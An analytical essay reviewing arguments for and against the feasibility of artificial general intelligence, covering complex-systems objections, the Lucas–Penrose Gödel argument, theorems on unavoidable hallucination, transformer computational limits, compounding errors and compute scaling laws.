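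A deeper reply comes from physics. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate anything a person could calculate by mechanically following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This is known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Classical Turing machines cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. On this principle, a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain if the brain is a finite physical system.

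Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody could set up the simulation, because it would require the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes. It would also require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings they exchange energy with. They argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

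The difficulty of measuring a brain is a strong objection to building AGI by simulating one particle by particle. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once somebody knows them. They deny only that anybody can obtain the model. A computer with the right program might therefore match a human mind, even if they are right that engineers cannot discover that program.

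The point about open environments seems mistaken. A simulated person would have to react to events as they happened, but would not have to predict everything around them, because real people can't do that either. An accurate simulation of a brain would react about as well as the brain does.

### Copying a brain or matching its performance

Rapaport disputes the premise that human-level intelligence requires a model of the human mind, quoting the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that "we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner workings of a process, from simulation, which produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any route. A pocket calculator, for example, simulates long division by hand, giving the same answer without following the steps children learn at school. In his view, AGI needs only simulation, and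 only well enough to fall within the range of human ability.

Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with weather forecasts also supports their argument less than it seems to. Although no rain falls when a computer simulates a storm, a computer that simulates a calculation produces a real answer. Rapaport thinks cognition is like calculation in this respect because it processes information.

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. People crash cars, misjudge emergencies, and miss puns. Every model leaves something out, including the models of the world that people act on. Landgrebe and Smith deny the charge, and their definition of an adequate model does tolerate harmless errors. But the definition also weakens their conclusion, because whether a partial model of human thought is good enough for an accountant's work depends on what accountants do, and a general claim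 about complex systems cannot settle that.

Simon makes a related distinction between predicting a particular thing and producing another of its kind. Nobody can predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, a program might fail to predict what a particular person will decide and still have human-level intelligence. Simon also draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but that musicians used to make real music.

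He also considers the suggestion that people handle complex systems in some way that computation could not, but finds that they mostly muddle through. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. A computer could easily follow a rule like that.

The remaining premise is that nobody can adequately model a complex system. Simon grants it for the sake of argument, but Rapaport thinks the book conflates the claim that mathematicians have no suitable method now with the claim that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim, and illustrate the kind of impossibility they mean with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that impossibility theorems reduce to a contradiction. Turing's proof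 derives one, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not. They explain why known methods fail, and appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that better ones will not come.

In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barrier would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined calculus either.

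### Landgrebe and Smith's predictions

Landgrebe and Smith made claims that were easier to test in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that AGI requires mastery of open-ended dialogue, which no mathematical model can capture. Models commonly assume that the next step depends only on the present state, but a remark may depend on something said long before or on a private memory. They also thought that conversation varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and that reinforcement learning, which improves a system by rewarding its successes, could not help because a machine cannot score a conversation as it scores a game of Go.

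They illustrated the problem with two sentences about animals. In the first, a salmon catches a smelt "because it was quick". In the second, an otter catches "it" because "it was slow". A reader needs some knowledge of the animals to work out that both the quick creature and the slow one are the salmon. At the time, the language model GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly in a test they cited.

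These claims have held up poorly. Modern language models use the whole preceding conversation and routinely resolve pronouns of this kind. Developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning, with scores based on human ratings of their replies. GPT-4.5 also passed for human in the Turing-test experiment that Chen and colleagues cite. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that they had already rejected Turing's original test as a criterion for AGI, and that typed chat lacks the gestures and shared surroundings of a full conversation. But most of their reasons for expecting failure applied to text as well, and engineers made this progress without the new kind of mathematics they had said was needed.

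In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith make a new prediction. If testers keep renewing their material and withhold it from training, they expect the results to show that machines cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training data. They concede that models already have some success on such tests, though with lower scores. The recent AI-generated proofs of open mathematical problems also count against the prediction as worded, since nobody had written those proofs before. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that mathematics is orderly, unlike the social world.

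A better test would then be whether a machine can hold a variety of jobs for months among people who behave unpredictably. If it could, either Landgrebe and Smith are wrong that such work requires an adequate model of the whole human mind, or engineers have obtained one. They could keep their conclusion by reserving the word "intelligence" for whatever humans do, but it would then have no bearing on forecasts such as the LEAP panel's, which concern performance. If the machine failed, that would support them only weakly, because one machine's failure cannot prove a claim about every possible machine. They say the same about the failings of particular benchmarks, which they also criticize.

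### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose later developed it. The argument starts from formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every step of a proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Lucas held that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025).

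Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, he constructed a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict G. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

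Lucas's argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose that some computer has all the mathematical ability of a human mathematician. The computer corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument depends on the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true, which Simon calls problematic. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F would have to capture all of the mathematician's own mathematical reasoning, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic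 in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. Even if a mathematician's reasoning did amount to a consistent system, the mathematician might be unable to tell which one.

Alan Turing had already considered an objection of this type. He replied that it assumes a machine that never makes mistakes, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* rejects his reply, arguing that a machine that makes random errors is still subject to incompleteness. Random errors do not let a machine compute anything fundamentally new, but Turing's reply doesn't require them to. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, and the statements of a machine that sometimes errs and later corrects itself, as people do, need not be consistent.

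*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) illustrates the simple argument's weakness with an imaginary experiment. An experimenter gives a subject the description of a Turing machine T and says that T computes everything the subject prints. The subject appeals to T's Gödel statement, and the experimenter asks whether the subject prints it. If T does compute the subject, T prints whatever the subject prints, so the subject gains no advantage over T. Penrose's later version tries to avoid this weakness. The subject gives a statement that they would assert on an assumption about T, and the aim is to derive a contradiction from the idea that the subject is T. This version is more careful, but the subject must still be certain that their own reasoning never leads to a falsehood.

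Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would not undermine most forecasts of AGI. Simon points out that people might be able to recognize the truth of each consistent formal system's Gödel statement, which that system cannot prove, and still rely only on computable abilities to deal with the world. Drafting a contract or planning a biology experiment, for example, does not require judging a Gödel statement.

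### What machine-proved mathematics shows

AI systems have recently produced computer-checked proofs on problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, including the Navier–Stokes result. These proofs do not refute Lucas and Penrose. A computer-checked proof is a derivation within a formal system, so if that system is consistent, the proof cannot establish the system's own Gödel statement. Their argument also did not imply that machines could not prove theorems that have ordinary proofs. A program could in principle find every such theorem by going through all possible proofs in order of length, although the search might take longer than the universe will last.

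The results do undermine a looser idea that people often associate with the argument, that finding deep and original proofs takes a kind of insight computation cannot supply. If human mathematicians needed such insight for their ordinary work, machines should have stalled on the hardest problems, but they have not.

A program can also take the step that Lucas says only people can take. It can prove that G is true if F is consistent, adopt the consistency of F as a new axiom, and then prove G. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, and the program can repeat the step. Human mathematicians are in much the same position, since they too can keep adding axioms they trust without being certain the result is consistent.

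Lucas and Penrose's conclusion is compatible with every theorem that a machine proves, so direct evidence for or against it would have to concern people. Their premise would gain support if someone could reliably tell which formal systems are consistent, however complicated the systems, but nobody has shown that they can do this.

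## Limits claimed for large language models

Landgrebe, Smith, Lucas and Penrose make arguments meant to apply to every possible computer. Other critics accept that some machine could reach AGI but doubt that a large language model can. They argue that these models must sometimes state falsehoods, that they compute too little before each word, that their errors accumulate, or that they lack something intelligence requires. Many of these arguments are about a network that reads a prompt and answers immediately, but developers now let models reason in writing, run programs, search the web and check their own work.

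### Theorems on unavoidable false answers

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as a court case that never happened. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no model can avoid hallucination entirely, under a mathematical definition. The paper assumes a "ground truth" function f that gives the one correct output for every possible prompt. It defines a model as any program that turns each prompt into an output in finite time. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one prompt.

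The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. We put all the models, at every stage of their training, in one numbered list and all the possible prompts in another. We then choose f so that it contradicts model 0 on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the list might look like this:

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
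|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so every model is wrong on at least one prompt. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, and therefore every current one. In a stronger version of the proof, the correct answer to prompt k differs from the outputs of models 0 through k. Such an answer always exists because there are infinitely many possible outputs. Model k is therefore wrong on prompt k and every later prompt.

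The theorem still applies to a model that reasons in steps, uses tools and checks its answers if the tools are programs too, because the whole system is still a program that turns prompts into outputs. More training doesn't help either, since the list includes every stage of training. But the theorem is too broad to show much about language models in particular. It applies equally to human minds if, as van Rooij and her co-authors accept, human thought is a form of computation. The function f in the proof is also constructed to contradict the models, whereas whether a shark is a mammal does not depend on what any model answers.

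Some real problems cannot be solved in every case by any program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of arguments for such limits, uses the example of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. If a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of corrections for those programs would produce a perfect method, which Turing proved impossible. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

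A model could still avoid stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know". Xu and his co-authors allow only one correct output per prompt, so that answer normally counts as an error in their framework. A program that always gave it would be useless, but it would never make anything up. Their theorem rules out a model that knows everything, a much weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

A model can also be wrong on infinitely many prompts yet almost never wrong in use. Suppose it fails on every prompt longer than a million words and succeeds on all the others. If only one prompt in a billion is that long, users will hardly ever see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that a suitable training method with enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired.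 They assume some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, but nothing about the structure of language. Their theorem shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum hallucination rate, though a learner that cannot rely on any structure may need an impractical amount of data to reach a low one.

A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Xu and his co-authors discuss as parallel work, is closer to practice. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, and models that are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often things turn out to be true. Even if its training data contain no errors, such a model hallucinates about these facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. Developers can still train a model afterwards to decline when it is unsure, but it then loses the calibration that the theorem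 assumes.

### Measured hallucination rates

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

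Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

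These percentages do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. The test's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to show the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. Users who need an answer might prefer Fable, but those who cannot check it might prefer Argon.

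The impossibility theorems do not easily explain these rates, because leading models differ by a factor of about fifteen. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, and changing the effort setting cannot change what is computable. Incentives are a better explanation. Mohsin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance.

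High rates of invented answers are still a serious objection to relying on some current models. A lawyer who made up an answer half the time they didn't know one would lose their job. However, the test measures how well a model answers without looking facts up, and a model at work can look them up, as lawyers do.

### Proofs and measurements in the 2025 synthesis

Mohsin and colleagues claim more than their proofs support. They argue that increasing model size, data and compute runs into intrinsic limits in five areas: hallucination, the use of long texts, reasoning, document retrieval, and combining text with images.

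The halting argument and the basic diagonal argument are sound. Their proof that every model errs infinitely often, a result that Xu and his co-authors do establish, contains a slip. It selects the model to contradict with the expression k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. They also show that a finite program cannot exactly reproduce every function that would take a longer program to describe. This is true of any finite system, and it does not settle whether an accountant or a chemist needs such functions.

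Another theorem is meant to show that learning arbitrary facts takes a prohibitive number of examples. For a million unrelated yes-or-no facts, an error tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 170 billion examples, leaving aside a constant factor. But the proof treats a number of examples known to be enough as the number required. A learner that stored each fact it saw would have a 95% chance of having seen all million after about 17 million random draws. Still, no learner can infer an arbitrary fact that is missing from its data.

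The synthesis offers a proof that a model learns little about links between distant passages of a long text if such links are rare in its training data. The proof covers only what the model learns from those positions, but a transformer, the kind of network in nearly all language models, applies the same weights at every position. Developers can also make such links less rare by training on more long documents.

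The measurements concern older models. Mohsin and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, effectively used only about half of the 128,000 word pieces it could accept. They also report that GPT-4 was over 90% accurate about famous people but under 40% accurate about obscure ones. These were real weaknesses, but measurements of two models cannot show that they are permanent. In one place, Mohsin and colleagues assume their conclusion by writing accuracy and creativity as two quantities with a fixed weighted total, so more of one trivially means less of the other.

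### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A better-established limit comes from the transformer's design. The network passes a text through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw information from earlier ones. The network can process all the positions in a text at once, which makes training fast, but the number of layers stays the same however long the problem is.

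Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and there is a written list of swaps. A person can find the ball by following the list one swap at a time, so a list twice as long takes twice as many steps. A transformer that must name the cup immediately has the same number of layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the precision of a transformer's arithmetic grows at most logarithmically with the length of the input, the transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every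 length.

The difficulty disappears if the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each step then needs only the last position and the next swap, and the number of passes grows with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a slightly idealized transformer that writes a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem in P. Like the universal approximation theorem, this shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. A model with tools could avoid that problem for the cups by writing and running a short program.

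Even a model that reasons in writing cannot solve problems outside P in a polynomial number of steps, but neither can any ordinary computer. For such a model, the one-pass limit therefore mainly affects how long it takes and how much it costs to run. That could still affect forecasts, because the LEAP panel's test caps running costs.

### Errors that multiply

Long chains of steps raise a different worry. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that language models cannot be made reliable because every word they write is another chance to leave the path to a correct answer. If the probability of an error at each step is e, and errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are correct is

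(1 − e)ⁿ.

With 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that one error ruins the whole task and that nobody ever repairs it. If the model catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

| Steps, at 99% accuracy each | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
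|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | under 1% | 61% |

If a model repairs a fixed share of its errors, its chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in LeCun's argument. But cutting the rate of unrepaired errors by a factor of ten lets the model handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Measured time horizons, the lengths of task that AI completes at a stated success rate, have grown in recent years, as one would expect if models are making fewer errors or repairing more of them.

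The independence assumption may make the models look more reliable than they are. Mohsin and colleagues describe "exposure bias", which arises because a model is trained on correct text but then has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. One error can therefore make the next more likely. Their formula cannot be right in general, because it adds an unbounded quantity to a probability, but the mechanism is plausible and would make long tasks harder than the table suggests. Reinforcement learning counteracts this effect, because the model trains on its own attempts and is rewarded if it recovers from a mistake.

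How many errors a model can catch depends on the field. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so an AI can produce a very long correct proof even if many of its attempted steps fail. Automatic tests catch many software faults but not all. Bad legal advice may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, and a model that reviews its own advice may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for long tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, which make up a good deal of professional work.

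### Claims of a missing ingredient

Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough for AGI, and critics have suggested several things that may be missing. LeCun proposes a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next, especially after an action. He argues that text conveys too little about the physical world for a system to learn such a model from it, and he favours training systems on video to predict events in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel.

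Language models have nevertheless acquired some usable knowledge of the physical world. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could do most of the basic tasks in its early robotics test, which measures how well models can understand, plan and act. HLMI would require much harder physical work than these tasks, though a poor grasp of physics would matter less for the LEAP test.

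Large language models may also be limited in learning from few examples. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word pieces, a gap that Bach objects to. However, a trained model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Inefficient training would not stop a system from passing a performance test such as the LEAP panel's, unless some occupations depend on knowledge for which there isn't much data.

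The absence of continual learning is harder to dismiss. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before releasing it, so a month of work for one employer leaves the model unchanged. It can use only what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. In long sessions, models used to compress their earlier work into a summary, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows.

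Notes can record that a client dislikes phone calls or that a certain test fails on Mondays, but it is less clear that they can replace the skill a person builds through months of practice. A fair test would compare a model's hundredth week in a job with its first, with the same notes available to a fresh copy. Kokotajlo replies that such weaknesses will fade once AI takes over AI research, but this holds only if AI can do that research without the missing ability.

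In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that the component language models lack is abstraction. They say the models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts and rules. For other fields, they propose first building explicit structures, such as a graph of how drugs, genes and diseases are related, and then using them to generate exercises for training small specialist models. To assess a new drug, a coordinating model would send the legal questions to one specialist and the biochemistry to another, then combine their answers.

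Belova and her co-authors acknowledge that transformers can learn to combine concepts in new ways, but say that success depends heavily on the training data and set-up. They argue that abstraction rarely emerges by default, which is a reason to expect slow or uneven progress outside mathematics and programming. They do not prove that large models cannot form abstractions, and their argument does not imply a permanent barrier.

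Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a team of specialists beats a single model. In their analysis, a single learner's error shrinks with the number of examples N roughly as N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. If a router sends each question to one of K specialists, the team's error shrinks roughly as K·N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest specialist task. Ignoring constant factors, the single learner's error is about 0.40 and the team's about 0.10 with 100 million examples, ten specialists, D = 20 and d = 4.

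The result depends on a perfect division of tasks and a router that almost never makes a mistake. It also assumes that the single learner cannot find the simpler structure itself. A large network might find it, and some large networks already contain an internal router that activates different parts for different inputs.

Even if Liao and colleagues are right, their argument counts only against reaching AGI with a single model. It favours AGI through agentic AI, which their full title calls "a foreseeable pathway to AGI". Belova and her co-authors likewise expect a society of specialists to approach AGI's breadth. The AGI Society's objection to adding up the abilities of separate systems would apply here, but a well-coordinated team of models, sold as a single system, could still pass the LEAP test.

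## Scaling laws and whether their inputs can keep growing

No date for AGI follows from the arguments so far. Forecasters who give one often start from the fact that language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute. The improvement is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. How useful the formula is for forecasting AGI depends on how far improvements in prediction move models toward AGI and on how long companies can keep buying more compute.

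### How researchers measure a scaling law

A model's loss is its prediction error on ordinary text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), researchers take the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text, and compute the negative of its natural logarithm. The result is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 2.30 for 10%. The loss is the average of these results over all tokens.

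Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's final loss and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. Together, these two terms make up the reducible error. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

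Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. This was a success for the method, since Chinchilla was about four times the size of the largest model in the experiments behind their conclusion.

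The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original team confirmed that a poor setting had made its fitting program stop too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had also made the fit worse. The old constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used, so the correction supports the original paper's practical advice. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another of the original paper's three fitting methods, so the exact numbers still deserve some caution.

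If a developer always divides compute between model size and data in the best way, the reducible error shrinks in proportion to

C^(−ab/(a + b)),

where C is the compute. With the original exponents, ab/(a + b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154), which is 0.70, and so removes about 30% of it. The corrected exponents give 34%. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute on the original exponents and about 50 times on the corrected ones.

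The corrected formula gives these values for a model like Chinchilla, if N and D grow equally:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.86 |

Increasing compute a thousandfold removes about 70% of the reducible error but less than 6% of the total loss. How much that improvement matters depends on what the model can do at each level of loss, which the formula doesn't include.

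### Why lower error does not date an ability

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so a model can lower it slightly by learning to spell rare surnames or by learning to check a legal argument. The formula does not distinguish between the two improvements.

Scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right, and the model's errors on each token are independent. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores about 1%. At 95% per token it scores 36%, and at 99% it scores 82%. Someone who watched only the final score would see it stay near zero for a long time, then rise quickly as if the model had gained a new ability.

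Researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped abruptly, got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, or showed no clear pattern. Small details of the set-up also mattered, as when a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

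Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. In one data set, a reading test showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy often follows a simple trend under controlled conditions but frequently departs from it in realistic training.

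Loss is more useful for comparing models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. Developers can forecast the loss of their next model quite well, so they can expect it to be more capable. But nobody knows what loss a model would need to do an accountant's job, so the loss curve alone cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

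### The dispute over diminishing returns

In February 2025, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" despite about half a trillion dollars of investment. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that month, and according to Transformer, a publication about AI, the model's disappointing reception seemed to confirm reports that larger training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Marcus was right that scaling had not produced AGI by then, but this doesn't show what further scaling would do, and one disappointing model is weak evidence about a trend.

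In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (December 2025) tried to measure how the gains from more training compute shrink. He plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute. He drew an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On this curve, 90% takes about 10²⁵ operations and 95% takes more than five times as many. Further along the curve, ten times the compute adds less than one percentage point. He concluded that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

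The curve cannot support that conclusion. An S-shaped curve always levels off, and no exam score can exceed 100%, so the flattening may only mean that the exam has become too easy to separate the best models. Two anchor points are too few to test whether the shape is right. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.154. The curve also reaches 90%, the supposed AGI level, at roughly the compute Shukla assigns to Claude 4.1, a model that already existed. It seems much more likely that 90% on this exam is a poor stand-in for AGI than that Claude 4.1 was close to AGI.

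A more general reply is that people misread graphs of exponential growth. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having missed that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year goes to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. The first two years look like stagnation on an ordinary graph, though the growth rate never changes. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

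The reverse happens near the top of a test. A rise from 90% to 95% looks modest but halves the number of mistakes, which can matter a great deal in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the accuracy per step that a model needs for a 50% chance of finishing a task without an error, assuming errors are independent and the model never corrects them. For tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, it needs accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling of the task's length takes a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first to 2 for the last.

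Both sides can therefore accept the same data. Each tenfold increase in compute costs more than the last and reduces a model's error by less, but it may still add more to the work the model can finish. Todd's reply does not prove that it will, because low scores may also stay low, and only later measurements can show whether they do.

### Newer ways to spend compute

The Chinchilla formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute in other ways, and the formula does not predict the resulting gains.

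One of these is reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate the model's many attempts at each problem. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

Developers can also let a finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. This adds nothing to the cost of training but makes every answer more expensive. Models built to do this, called reasoning models, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that the best score on the group's combined benchmark index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

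An agent works in a loop. It writes a plan, runs a program or a search, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours and with several copies working in parallel. Todd counts pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the software around agents as separate drivers of progress, and finds that all four have kept working so far.

These methods are a good answer to the claim that progress had to stop when pretraining became less rewarding. But they also need computing power, much of it for running models rather than training them. Belova and colleagues point out that reasoning models can multiply the compute per question by orders of magnitude, so most of the energy now goes into answering users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in May 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In the year to November, the world's capacity to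 run agents grew 4.6-fold, partly through greater efficiency, since the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Chips and money

Compute for training leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, so rising budgets and better chips roughly account for the growth in compute, with budgets contributing most of it.

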